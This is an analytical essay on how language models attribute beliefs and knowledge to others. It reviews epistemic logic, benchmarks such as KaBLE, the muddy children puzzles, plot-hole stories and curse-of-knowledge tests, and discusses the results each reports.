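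Alonzo Church, a logician, replied that the doubt is about words. The doubter wonders whether everyone who accepts a sentence with "fortnight" would accept the same sentence with "fourteen days". That seems right for someone who has only half learned the word. Suppose Ravi thinks that a fortnight is ten days, and a shop assistant tells him that a sale starting today will last a fortnight. Church and Mates could disagree about whether Ravi believes that the sale will last fourteen days, but neither would expect him to come to it on day twelve, because he would think it had ended.

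### Letting Ravi miss the conversion

Logicians have proposed several changes to the standard account. The simplest is to drop possible worlds and list the sentences that Ravi knows. "The oven is at 200°C" is on the list and "the oven is at 392°F" is not. This describes him correctly, but it doesn't explain why he knows one sentence and not the other, and we can't use it to work out whether he knows a sentence that nobody has already classified.

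A subtler change keeps the worlds but adds the condition that the agent is aware of the statement. In Halpern and Pucella's version, an agent knows p if and only if p is true in every world that she considers possible and she is aware of p. This suits cases in which the agent lacks a concept. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, adapt an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker about William III of England, who died in 1702. William could judge whether England could avoid a war with France, but he had no concept of nuclear war. The statement "England can avoid war with France, and either it can avoid nuclear war with France or it can't" is equivalent to "England can avoid war with France", because its second half cannot be false. William had a view on the shorter statement but not on the longer one.

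Kubyshkina and Petrolo propose a logic of ignorance for such cases. Each statement has a topic, and an agent is ignorant of whether p is true if she does not grasp the topic of p, or if p is true in some of the worlds she considers possible and false in others.

Ravi doesn't fit either scheme well. He is aware of the statement that the oven should be at 392°F, since he is reading the recipe. A logician could still exclude "the oven is at 392°F" from the statements Ravi is aware of, but "awareness" would then just mean whatever he has worked out. The logic of topics has a similar difficulty. If Ravi grasps Fahrenheit temperatures, he counts as knowing that the oven is at 392°F. If he doesn't, he counts as not knowing even that the oven either is or isn't at 392°F, which he can work out without converting anything.

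Requiring awareness also fails to describe the version of Ravi who turns the oven up. He believes that the oven is at 200°C and that it is not at 392°F, and there is no possible world where both are true. Requiring awareness can only take beliefs away from an agent, so it cannot give Ravi a combination of beliefs that the possible worlds rule out.

Impossible worlds can represent that belief. The worlds that seem possible to an agent may then include some where logic or arithmetic fails, and the theorist stipulates what is true in them. In Ravi's worlds, the oven is at 200°C and not at 392°F. The drawback is that this approach puts almost no limits on what an agent can know. Halpern and Pucella give a proof that, for any finite list of sentences, there is a model of this kind in which the agent knows exactly the sentences on the list. No general law of knowledge therefore holds in all these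 models, and Ravi could know that the oven is on and hot without knowing that it is on. If at least one of the worlds that seem possible to him must be genuinely possible, then everything he knows must be consistent, but this requirement again rules out the case where Ravi turns the oven up.

Another approach is to describe what an agent can compute. An algorithm represents Ravi and returns "Yes", "No" or "?" for each statement. It returns "Yes" for "the oven is at 200°C" and "?" for "the oven is at 392°F". Once Ravi finds a conversion table, the second answer also becomes "Yes". This approach fits Ravi's problem best, because he has all the facts he needs but lacks a method. But someone has to write the algorithm, which requires detailed knowledge of what Ravi can and can't do.

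Philosophers more often turn to structured content, the idea that what someone believes has parts, much as a sentence does. Whether this helps depends on what the parts are. Salmon and Soames build propositions from the things and properties that words stand for. But 200°C and 392°F are the same temperature, so on their view the two statements may well express one proposition, which Ravi believes. If the parts are instead ways of thinking about those things and properties, the statements differ, because only one involves the number 200 and the Celsius scale. The theory must then explain why almost nobody can believe that the oven is on and hot without believing that it is hot and on, even though the parts are in a different order. Synonyms also remain a problem unless each word is tied to its own way of thinking.

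Under all these repairs, we can no longer automatically infer one belief from another. That inference was wrong about Ravi and the recipe, but it was often useful. For example, people who know that Ravi believes his oven is at 200°C can tell that he won't touch the rack with his bare hand, without being told that he believes the rack is hot.

### An answer key built on closure

The author of a test has to decide which of these steps to count as correct, and one early test accepted all of them. Cohen, in *Exploring RoBERTa's theory of mind through textual entailment*, gave a model pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second. A program made the items by putting a name and a verb in front of an ordinary descriptive sentence, as in "Michael knows that a black race car starts up". Three rules supplied the answers:

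- If someone knows, sees or remembers that X, then X is true.
- If someone believes, thinks or suspects that X, X may still be false.
- If X entails Y, then "S believes X" entails "S believes Y", and likewise for knowing and the other verbs.

The last rule is closure. Cohen concedes that closure is not strictly true, since Bob "might believe X without realizing that X implies Y". He defends it as a common-sense assumption that a competent model should apply.

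That defence is fair for these items. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, later included Cohen's task under the name "epistemic reasoning". In the first sentence of one item, Isabella recognizes that "a crowd walks about a square at night" in drifting smoke or fog. The second sentence is "Isabella recognizes that a group of people walks in the square." Anyone who recognizes a crowd recognizes a group of people, so "entailment" is the sensible answer, and closure gives it.

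The problem with this rule is that it doesn't depend on what Isabella knows. It would also mark "Ravi believes that the oven is at 392°F" as following from his belief that it is at 200°C, even if he doesn't know the two temperatures are equal, and a model that answered otherwise would be marked wrong. Cohen makes an exception for forgetting, because someone can forget X without forgetting everything that X entails. But this exception also depends only on the verb, like the labels in the test on GPT-2 and BERT. No item includes information about what the agent has failed to work out.

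Cohen's results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show that a high score on closure can mean little. He tested a version of RoBERTa trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, then trained it further in two ways. The first taught it that beliefs can be false, and the second also included examples about two people with different beliefs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers where X entails Y.

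| Inference | Answer key | Original model | After first extra training | After second extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, so Y | Valid | 92.3 | 93.3 | 89.0 |
| Ann believes X, so Ann believes Y | Valid | 93.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Ann knows X, so Ann knows Y | Valid | 92.6 | 93.3 | 0 |
| Ann believes X, so Bob believes Y | Not valid | 27.0 | 99.6 | 100 |
| Ann knows X, so Bob knows Y | Not valid | 28.3 | 1.3 | 100 |

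The original model seems to have correctly attributed the obvious conclusion to Ann, but it usually attributed it to Bob as well, even though Bob might never have heard of X. It had apparently compared X with Y and ignored the words in front of them. It also nearly always accepted "Michael thinks that X, so X". After the first round of extra training, it rejected almost everything containing "believes" and accepted almost everything containing "knows". After the second round, it rejected all four kinds of inference about Ann and Bob.

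Newer models do better on the BIG-bench version. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on it in *Beyond Confidence*, a study of whether models can predict their own mistakes. The models ranged from small open ones to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and averaged 82% accuracy. That average covers all the kinds of inference in the task, so it does not measure how the models handled closure in particular. Some of the answers marked wrong could even have been ones that allowed for an agent missing an implication.

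### Muddy children

In some puzzles, closure is part of the rules. Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) tested models on a family of these puzzles in *Beyond Memorization*. In the best known, the muddy children puzzle, a father tells his children that at least one of them has a muddy forehead. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not their own. The father then asks, round after round, whether they know if they are muddy.

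Suppose there are two children, Ana, who is muddy, and Ben, who is clean. Ana sees that Ben's forehead is clean, so the mud must be on hers, and in the first round she says that she knows. Ben sees Ana's mud and can't yet tell whether he is muddy too. After she answers, he knows that he is clean, because she could not have known if he had been muddy.

Ben relies on Ana having worked out what she could. If she had been slow and said "I don't know", he would have wrongly concluded that he was muddy. The puzzle rules this out by treating every child as a perfect reasoner, and so does Gabay and colleagues' program for finding the right answers. The program starts with every arrangement of mud that fits the father's announcement. After each round, it deletes those in which perfect reasoners would have answered differently.

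In the study, a model played one of ten children. The prompt described what that child could see and what everyone had said so far, and the model had to answer a question about its own forehead in the first round where the answer could be worked out. Each child could see all the others in half of the 1,400 puzzles, and only a random selection of them in the rest. Every puzzle used one of three classic stories or four new ones, such as one about gymnasts who learn which of the others have reached the final.

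The table shows F1 scores for the four models in the main comparison. The F1 score combines how often a model's "yes" and "no" answers were right with how many of the cases it found. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Sees everyone, classic story | Sees everyone, new story | Sees some, classic story | Sees some, new story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
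| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |

Changing the story barely hurt models' performance when everyone could see everyone else. In those puzzles, if k children are muddy and the father says that at least q are, the muddy children first know their own state in round k − q + 1, and the clean children know theirs one round later. With four muddy children and an announcement of "at least one", the muddy children first know in round 4. A model that recognises the puzzle can count rounds without considering what any child thinks.

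No such formula exists when each child sees only some of the others. In those puzzles the father always announced that at least eight of the ten children were muddy, which leaves 56 possible arrangements, and the model had to work out which ones each child could rule out. Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models do well by matching a puzzle to a familiar pattern, and that their ability to reason about knowledge is limited. The scores fit that conclusion, but the harder puzzles also require a much longer calculation. A puzzle with as many cases to eliminate, but no need to reason about what anyone knows, would help to separate the two difficulties.

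Five other models, including Claude Opus 4.6, scored between 46% and 52% on the classic muddy-children puzzle, where guessing would give 50%. The prompt asked for the answer before the explanation, so a model could work through the puzzle first only if it reasoned before replying. This probably explains some of these scores.

The puzzles don't directly test a case like Ravi's. No child in them misses an inference, so a model could solve all 1,400 and still assume that Ravi converts temperatures in his head. A model that allowed for a child missing an inference would score lower.

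### How freely people credit others with conclusions

People often assume that others have drawn a conclusion, sometimes too readily, though they do not treat one another as perfect reasoners. In *Naïve epistemics*, Bio and Khemlani propose that we picture what a person knows as a small set of possible situations, each tagged with that person's name. We combine the situations that have the same tag and assume by default that the person has drawn whatever conclusions we draw from the combination.

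This default is narrower than closure. If Olga knows that there is a queen in the deck, it follows logically that there is a queen or a king. Bio and Khemlani argue that it would still be odd to conclude that she knows this, since nobody has mentioned a king.

One of their examples has the same form as the oven problem. Toni knows that if there is an ace in the deck, there is a queen, and Olga knows that there is an ace. Like Ravi, Olga knows the fact but not the rule, so we should not say that she knows about the queen. But because we know both, we can easily infer that there is a queen and mistakenly tag that conclusion as something Olga knows.

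Bio and Khemlani's main experiments tested the reverse case, in which the agent knows a rule but not the fact it depends on. In one scenario, Taylor is in the study during a scavenger hunt, and the library is locked. Taylor knows that if there is a globe in the library, the password is "pear", and the library does contain a globe. Participants stated what followed by assembling ready-made phrases into a sentence. The right answer is that the password is "pear", but many people answered that Taylor *knows* the password is "pear", which Bio and Khemlani call an omniscience error.

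In the first experiment, 54 people made such errors on 44% of trials. That figure is somewhat inflated, because in half the problems the agent was in the unlocked library with the globe. Participants could reasonably think the agent had seen it, but the researchers counted that answer as an error. When the library was locked, the rate was 33%.

Telling people that the agent did not know about the globe reduced the errors, but people still made them on 27% of trials in one experiment with this warning and on 17% in another. In the latter, people made more errors when asked what the agent could conclude (21%) than when asked what they themselves could conclude (13%). The ready-made phrases may have encouraged people to mention knowledge. When a further 55 participants typed their own answers to problems like those in the first experiment, without the warning, the error rate was 13%.

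So it would be unfair to expect a model never to make this mistake without checking how often people make it on the same items. But these rates are only a rough guide to Ravi's case, because Taylor didn't know a fact about the library, while Ravi doesn't know a conversion rule. People might find it harder to set aside a conversion they know by heart than something they have just read about a globe.

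### What a test with Ravi would need

Someone who attributes beliefs well assumes by default that an agent makes the inferences nearly everyone makes. If a story says that Ravi believes the oven is at 200°C, a good attributor assumes he also believes it is hotter than 150°C. If the story adds that he can't convert to Fahrenheit, the attributor stops assuming he believes the oven is at 392°F, but leaves his other beliefs unchanged and still expects him to reach for his oven gloves. If Ravi then uses a conversion table, the attributor can assume the Fahrenheit belief again.

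A test could tell the story in three versions: Ravi never learned the conversion, he knows it well, or he never learned it but has just used a conversion table on the flour packet. After each version, the test would ask whether he will put the loaf in now and whether he will take hold of the hot rack with his bare hand. A model that relies on closure would predict that he puts the loaf in every time. A model that gives too much weight to the word "never" would predict that he leaves the loaf on the counter in the third version, and might even predict that he grabs the rack and burns his hand. To get full marks, a model would have to answer both questions correctly in every version.

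No published test of language models appears to check this. A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns more generally that a system that assumes people are perfectly rational may fail when their reasoning is biased. The nearest work comes from education, where developers want models to play pupils so that teachers can practise on them. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that such a model needs an "epistemic boundary", a statement of which concepts and strategies the pupil can use at a given moment and what gaps and misconceptions the pupil has.

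Telling a model to act like a child is not enough to make it reason like one. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), six models took a reading test in the role of fifth-graders and answered between 96% and 99% of the questions correctly, while real pupils averaged 69%. However, naming a school year is a vague instruction because it does not specify which inferences the pupil would miss.

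*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) gives its simulated pupils more detailed profiles, which list what each pupil has mastered, what they get wrong and where their reasoning should stop. The researchers checked 3,339 utterances from 130 conversations between human teachers and these pupils for "competence leakage", in which the model shows knowledge or reasoning that does not fit the profile. A pupil who had never learned to convert temperatures would suit this design well. But playing a pupil is a different task from saying what the pupil believes. A model might correctly predict that Ravi will leave his loaf on the counter but, when asked to play him, put the loaf straight in the oven.

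## Keeping the agent's knowledge apart from the model's own

Unlike Mara, the reader knows that Mr Okafor is Finch, and therefore that Finch is next door and a letter could reach him in a minute. To predict where Mara will take the letter, the reader must set this knowledge aside. A reader who fails shows reality bias, like the children who pointed to where Sally's marble really was. Psychologists call the underlying difficulty the curse of knowledge. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, describes it as trouble setting aside what one knows when reasoning about someone who knows less.

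This mistake is easier to make with Mara's story than with Maxi's. Maxi's story mentions both the cupboard and the drawer, and the chocolate was in the cupboard at first, so a model can answer with something that used to be true. In Mara's story, Finch and Mr Okafor were always the same person, so to answer correctly about her beliefs, a model has to reason from a situation that never existed. The story may mention that situation only by saying what Mara doesn't know.

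### Two sources of the unwanted fact

The story states outright that Mr Okafor is Finch, so a model can learn this from the story even though Mara doesn't know it. A model can also have learned such a fact in training. For example, a model trained on text about Mark Twain can identify him as Samuel Clemens whether or not the story mentions it. A test writer can remove a sentence from a story more easily than a fact from a trained model.

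This makes a score on Superman and Clark Kent hard to interpret. A model could score higher because it remembers that Lois Lane doesn't know they are the same person, or lower because the identity is so familiar. Her ignorance is a stock example even in work on databases. *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs* (2026), a paper on recording the sources of statements, discusses the "Superman paradox" and gives "Lois Lane thinks that Clark Kent can fly" as the inference to avoid.

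### "Knows" and "believes"

"Mara believes that Finch lives abroad" is true, but "Mara knows that Finch lives abroad" can't be, because he lives next door. Linguists call "know", "realise" and "remember" factive verbs because what follows "that" has to be true. "Believe", "think" and "suspect" are non-factive, so what follows "that" may be true or false.

A sentence with a factive verb such as "know" still implies that the fact is true when the sentence is negated. "Mara does not know that Mr Okafor is Finch" conveys that he is Finch, whereas "Mara does not believe that Mr Okafor is Finch" doesn't. So the most natural way to tell a model about Mara's ignorance also gives it the fact she is missing. The writer could say only that Mara believes they are two people, but then the model would have no conflicting information to set aside unless it had learned the truth elsewhere.

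Non-factive verbs such as "thinks" can also hint at the answer. A speaker who says "John thinks" instead of "John knows" may seem to doubt that John is right. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of 41 open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download), found that "thinks" makes both people and models more likely to attribute a false belief. A test that describes what Mara "thinks" may therefore be slightly easier than one that only describes what she does.

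### KaBLE: 13,000 questions about belief, knowledge and fact

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, introduced KaBLE, a benchmark in which the unwanted fact comes from the model's training. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, describes how they built it. They began with 1,000 sentences on ten subjects, including history, mathematics and medicine. They checked the true half against sources such as Britannica and NASA, and made the false half by changing key details in true sentences. They then used the sentences in 13 tasks, which gave 13,000 questions.

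In some tasks, the model must verify a statement, presented on its own or after "I know that". In others, it must confirm a belief held by the speaker ("I believe that X. Do I believe that X?") or by James or Mary. The remaining tasks involve layers of knowledge, such as "James knows that Mary knows that X". For the first-person belief question, the answer key always has "yes", because the speaker has just stated the belief.

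The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covers 24 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2 Flash and DeepSeek R1. The averages below come from Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release about the article. "Newer" means GPT-4o (May 2024) and later models.

| Measure | Older models | Newer models |
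|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when verifying true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy when verifying false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| Drop from true to false beliefs, "I believe that…" | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Drop from true to false beliefs, "Mary believes that…" | 15.5% | 1.6% |

GPT-4o confirmed 98.2% of the speaker's true beliefs but only 64.4% of the false ones. DeepSeek R1's rate fell from over 90% for true beliefs to 14.4% for false ones. James Zou, the senior researcher, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). If he tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use, it explains that the 10% figure is a myth and does not acknowledge his belief.

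The last row of the table matters most for Mara because questions about her are in the third person. Dolan reports that newer models, from 2024 and 2025, correctly attributed false beliefs to people such as James and Mary 95% of the time, compared with 62.6% when the false belief was the speaker's own. These models could therefore usually attribute a belief to a third person even when it contradicted the model's own knowledge.

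These third-person questions are easy, though. "Mary believes that X. Does Mary believe that X?" repeats the same words, so a model can answer by matching them. It can't do that if it is told what Mara believes of Finch and then asked whether she believes that *Mr Okafor* lives abroad. A high third-person score shows only that a model's knowledge of the facts does not stop it from repeating what Mary believes.

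Small changes in wording also affected the results. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs fell from 94.2% to 63.6% when the question was "Do I *really* believe that X?" Dolan presents this as a sign of superficial pattern matching, but "really" changes what the question means. A person who asks "Do I really believe that?" may be inviting doubt, and an answer other than "yes" is then less clearly wrong.

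Models also had trouble with factive verbs. When a speaker claimed to know something false, the models rarely pointed out that nobody can know a falsehood. They usually tried to verify the statement or rejected it. On the layered questions, Gemini 2 Flash did well but others struggled, and even correct answers came with inconsistent reasoning. Sometimes a model relied on the rule that knowledge implies truth, and sometimes it treated James's and Mary's knowledge as irrelevant.

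### Eighteen ways to state a belief

KaBLE's first-person result depends heavily on the verb. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, Nguyen and Salim (August 2026) asked ten open-weight models the first-person question, replacing "believe" with 18 different expressions. Each model answered 18,000 questions. On average, models confirmed true beliefs 28 percentage points more often than false ones when the verb was "believe". The gap was 50 points for "I vaguely remember" and 49 for "I am certain". For "I seriously doubt" it was −14 points, so models did better when the claim was false.

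Nguyen and Salim attribute this to "task confusion", in which the model answers whether X is true instead of whether the speaker believes it. This fits the reversal for "doubt", because when X is false, a model that checks X instead of the speaker's belief will treat the doubt as correct and answer "yes", which is also the right answer to whether the speaker doubts X.

They also had another model label 9,000 of the models' written chains of reasoning. In 42.9% of these, the model mainly checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, those chains led to the right answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. To test whether fact-checking caused the errors, they added a sentence to the prompt that either required fact-checking or ruled it out. Across "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", accuracy on false claims was 48.3% with no added sentence, 37.2%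 when fact-checking was required and 80.7% when it was ruled out.

The averages conceal very large differences between models. This table shows the percentage of beliefs each model confirmed when the verb was "believe":

| Model | True claims | False claims | False claims, told not to fact-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41 | 25 | 66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 51 | 92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 93 | 100 |
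| Gemma 3 4B | 96 | 79 | 97 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99 | 91 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 85 | 28 | 90 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 92 | 35 | 87 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 | 85 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94 | 33 | 96 |

One weakness of the answer key is that "remember" is a factive verb, so there is a case for answering "no" when a speaker claims to remember something that never happened. This may explain part of the largest gap, although "am certain" is non-factive and its gap is almost as big.

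The other weakness is that "yes" is always correct, so a model's score would also rise if telling it not to fact-check only made it more agreeable. Nguyen and Salim moved "yes" to different positions among the options, which rules out a preference for the first option but not a preference for the word "yes". They leave questions such as "I believe X. Do I not believe X?" for later work, and these would help to show whether agreeableness explains the higher score.

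They reduced the attention Llama 3.1 8B gave to the claim, meaning the weight it placed on those words as it produced each word of its answer. Its accuracy at confirming beliefs rose from 73.9% to 82.4%, while its accuracy at judging whether claims were true barely changed (80.7% to 79.6%). If the model had merely become more inclined to say "yes", it would have accepted more false claims. The same change made one other model worse and did little for the rest.

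The claim in the journal article's title that models "cannot reliably distinguish" belief from fact looks too strong given these results. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B confirmed more than 90% of false beliefs without help and all of them with one extra sentence. The narrower finding, that many models answer about the facts when asked about the speaker, still holds. How often they do so depends on the model and the verb, and Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading closed models.

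### Is a model that corrects the speaker making a mistake?

Someone who believes that humans use 10% of their brains is usually better off hearing that it is a myth. People also seldom ask a chatbot what they themselves believe, so a model could reasonably treat the question as an indirect request for the facts. On this defence, the model identifies the speaker's belief correctly and offers a correction because that is more helpful. The third-person results support this defence, since newer models attribute false beliefs to Mary with little difficulty when she isn't there to be corrected.

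But a helpful model can correct a false belief and still acknowledge that the speaker holds it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT*, Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School says that correcting false information is fine, but the system should first register what the speaker believes. Zou gives the example of a tutor, who has to recognise what a student is confused about in order to help. "Yes, you believe that, but it's a myth" would satisfy both of them, whereas even a well-meant "no" would wrongly deny that the speaker holds the belief.

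The written reasoning also shows a model misreading the question rather than trying to help. One speaker "supposed" that Pope Urban III called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B began, "The question asks if the statement within it is true," then found two historical errors and answered "no". Its reasoning doesn't show what it would have said about the speaker if it had read the question correctly. The defence that a model is trying to help therefore applies to some of these answers but not this one, and it can't justify having a fictional character act on a fact he never learned.

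### Characters who act on what they cannot know

Mark throws a stick for his dog, Rufus. Rufus stops deep in the brush beside a bleeding, barely conscious person. Mark calls, but Rufus does not come back. Will Mark look for Rufus or call 911?

For *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (January 2026), Yang, Zhao and colleagues collected 500 stories from the internet, summarised them, and used GPT-5 to find or add a fact that a character could not know but that would change what the character did. In one example, a character will look for Rufus because he doesn't know about an injured person. In the first task, the model reads passages averaging 93 words and chooses between two next actions for each. The researchers removed any explicit statement that the character lacked the fact, so the model had to infer this.

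Mark's story is like Mara's and unlike Maxi's in that nothing changes while Mark is away, so the model can't answer by describing an earlier state of affairs. The person is in the brush, just as Mr Okafor is Finch, but the character can't act on this fact, so the model has to leave it out when predicting what the character does.

In the second task, the model reads a longer story, averaging 601 words, and decides whether it is consistent. Half of the 1,000 stories contain a plot hole in which a character says or does something that depends on knowledge the character could not have. The table gives percentages for some of the models and for people.

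| | Right next action | Sound stories accepted | Plot holes noticed | Stories judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49 | 92 | 10 | 51 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 58 | 85 | 30 | 58 |
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning) | 61 | 93 | 27 | 60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67 | 28 | 86 | 57 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 69 | 88 | 48 | 68 |
| People | 92 | 82 | 70 | 76 |

GPT-4o did no better than chance on the next-action task. On the plot-hole task, it accepted nearly every story, while Gemini 3 Pro found fault with most of them, including the sound ones. More reasoning made no clear difference. The human scores are approximate because they come from two people who answered 50 questions per task, but that imprecision can't explain the wide gap between human and model scores on the first task.

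Some of the gap may come from how models read stories. An injured stranger who appears in the second sentence usually matters to the plot, so a model that treats the question as "What happens next in this story?" may choose the call to 911. When Yang and colleagues told the models to attend to what the characters knew, accuracy rose by an average of 14.8 points on the next action and 12.6 points on the plot holes, and the best model reached 85% on the first task. They infer that models do not understand how people's actions depend on what they know. But a one-line reminder can hardly have taught the models this, so the improvement suggests that they could often work out what a character knew but did not do so unprompted.

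GPT-5's 58% also contrasts with its near-perfect results on a more direct test of the curse of knowledge, published in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*. On that test, GPT-4o-mini ignored beliefs altogether, and GPT-4o sometimes confused tracking a place with tracking a particular object.

Zhang's study from October 2026 tested newer models, and the best of them did much better. The model plays a game character while two people talk, either in a language the character doesn't understand or too far away for the character to hear. The prompt contains both the conversation and a record of what the character can understand or hear. A companion then asks what the people said. Each of the 480 scenes has a twin that differs only in the hidden fact, such as the object and place the speakers mention. A character that names the twin's fact must be guessing,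 so Zhang subtracts the rate of those answers from the rate of answers that name the real fact.

Across 11 open-weight models, characters used information from speech they could not understand 67 points more often than guessing would explain, and from speech they could not hear 72 points more often. Most of these models answered correctly when Zhang asked them separately what the character could perceive. One character mentioned that the speakers were discussing an envelope, then said, "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

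GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 almost never made this mistake (1 point or less), and Claude Opus 5.5 rarely did. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 26 points on foreign speech, but only 3 when it reasoned at greater length. A model that avoids the mistake with one prompt might still make it when incidental details of the prompt change. Gemma-4-31B went from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the record, and changing several features together raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21.

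### Stating the ignorance or hiding the fact

A common remedy is to remove everything the character doesn't know before asking the question. In SimToM, a 2024 method, the model first rewrites the story without the events the character missed, then answers from that version. *PICTURE* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) instead proposes keeping the events and stating explicitly what the character doesn't know.

They first tested the idea on false-belief stories with a record of who had perceived each event. Before every event that a character missed, they inserted a phrase such as "Liam does not know that". Models improved substantially on the false-belief questions and did no worse on the true-belief ones. PICTURE uses two prompts instead of the inserted phrase. The first asks the model to think step by step and work out what the character does and does not know, and the second asks for the final answer.

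Jeon and Lee tested the method on three benchmarks. BigToM has fairly natural stories, ToMi has stories built from templates, and FANToM has conversations that people leave and rejoin. The table shows the percentage of false-belief questions that two of the models answered correctly.

| Model | Method | BigToM | ToMi | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Answer at once | 88.6 | 80.2 | 52.5 |
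| GPT-4o | Step by step | 90.2 | 83.3 | 76.8 |
| GPT-4o | SimToM | 91.5 | 88.1 | 79.6 |
| GPT-4o | PICTURE | 96.5 | 90.5 | 91.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Answer at once | 61.3 | 62.3 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Step by step | 73.3 | 72.0 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | SimToM | 74.3 | 75.0 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | PICTURE | 95.0 | 85.3 | 67.1 |

Hiding events caused errors partly because the models hid the wrong ones. In one ToMi story, Liam is in the front yard when the radish is in the crate, and he leaves before Owen moves it to a bottle. Using SimToM, GPT-3.5 deleted both the crate and the bottle, then guessed that Liam would look in the bottle. Across 50 false-belief questions, it removed something the character knew in 30% of cases and kept something the character didn't know in 18%. With PICTURE, these error rates fell to 6% and 2%.

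Step-by-step reasoning alone does not explain the gain. When Jeon and Lee added it to SimToM, GPT-3.5 scored 74.2% on BigToM, compared with 86.0% with PICTURE. When they kept PICTURE's reasoning but had the model delete the unknown events afterwards, the FANToM score fell from 58.1% to 34.6%. All the models they tested are much weaker than the current best models, which may need less help.

Showing models only what the character observed stopped the leaks in Zhang's experiments, which seems to favour the opposite remedy. But software removed the hidden content using an accurate record of what the character could perceive, so the model could not delete the wrong thing. Telling the model what the character did not know was less effective in those scenes. A sentence saying that the character did not speak the language lowered the use of foreign speech by 33 points, but six of the 11 open-weight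 models still used it at rates 39 to 69 points above chance.

Hiding events is harder when the agent's ignorance concerns two names. Mara watches Mr Okafor type Finch's column, so a filter based on what she saw would keep that event, which reveals that her neighbour is Finch. To give her view, the filter would have to rewrite the sentence as "Mr Okafor types at his desk". PICTURE could keep the sentence and add that Mara does not know that the man at the desk is Finch, although Jeon and Lee did not test stories of this kind. If the names were Clemens and Twain, even a perfect rewrite would not remove the identity from the model, which learned it in training.

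## What success on standard false-belief tests shows

Mara will look for Mr Okafor's spare key under the flowerpot, because she was at work when he moved it to the shed. A current language model that reads this story will almost certainly say so. It is natural to conclude that the model has worked out what Mara believes. The argument for that conclusion has two premises:

1. Language models pass false-belief tests.
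2. Anything that passes a false-belief test must represent the agent's epistemic state.
3. So language models represent the agent's epistemic state.

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski turned this argument into a dilemma. Ullman (2023) paraphrases it in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*: either the standard tests are valid and models that pass them have a theory of mind, or those models have none and psychologists may have to scrap the tests. Kosinski chose the first option. Ullman denied that the models really passed, and added that even if a model did pass, no one would have to choose between these options.

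### A bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate"

In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. When GPT-3.5 continued the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of", it gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. After a sentence in which she opens the bag and looks, it gave "popcorn" a probability of 100%. The model apparently distinguished Sam's belief from the bag's actual contents. Kosinski also compared 11 models. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) gives GPT-4's score, which matched that of six-year-olds, as 75%.

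Ullman changed the stories in ways that should have changed GPT-3.5's answers. He made four changes to the popcorn story and four to a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box while John is at school.

| Change to the story | Right answer | GPT-3.5's answer | Probability it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | Chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Not chocolate | Chocolate | 98% |
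| A friend she believes has told her it holds popcorn | Popcorn | Chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | Chocolate | 87% |
| Both of the cat's containers are transparent | New place | Old place | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around | New place | Old place | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | New place | Old place | 97% |
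| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | New place | Old place | 99% |

The last change is the most damaging because it adds nothing difficult to the scene. Mark put the cat in the box himself, and GPT-3.5 still answered that he thinks it is in the basket. A model that had learned only that people in such stories look in the wrong place would give the same answer. GPT-3.5 did partly adjust to the transparent bag, favouring popcorn over chocolate by 58% to 36% when the sentence was about what Sam loves eating. But a stray double space in an earlier version of the prompt alone had switched that answer to chocolate.

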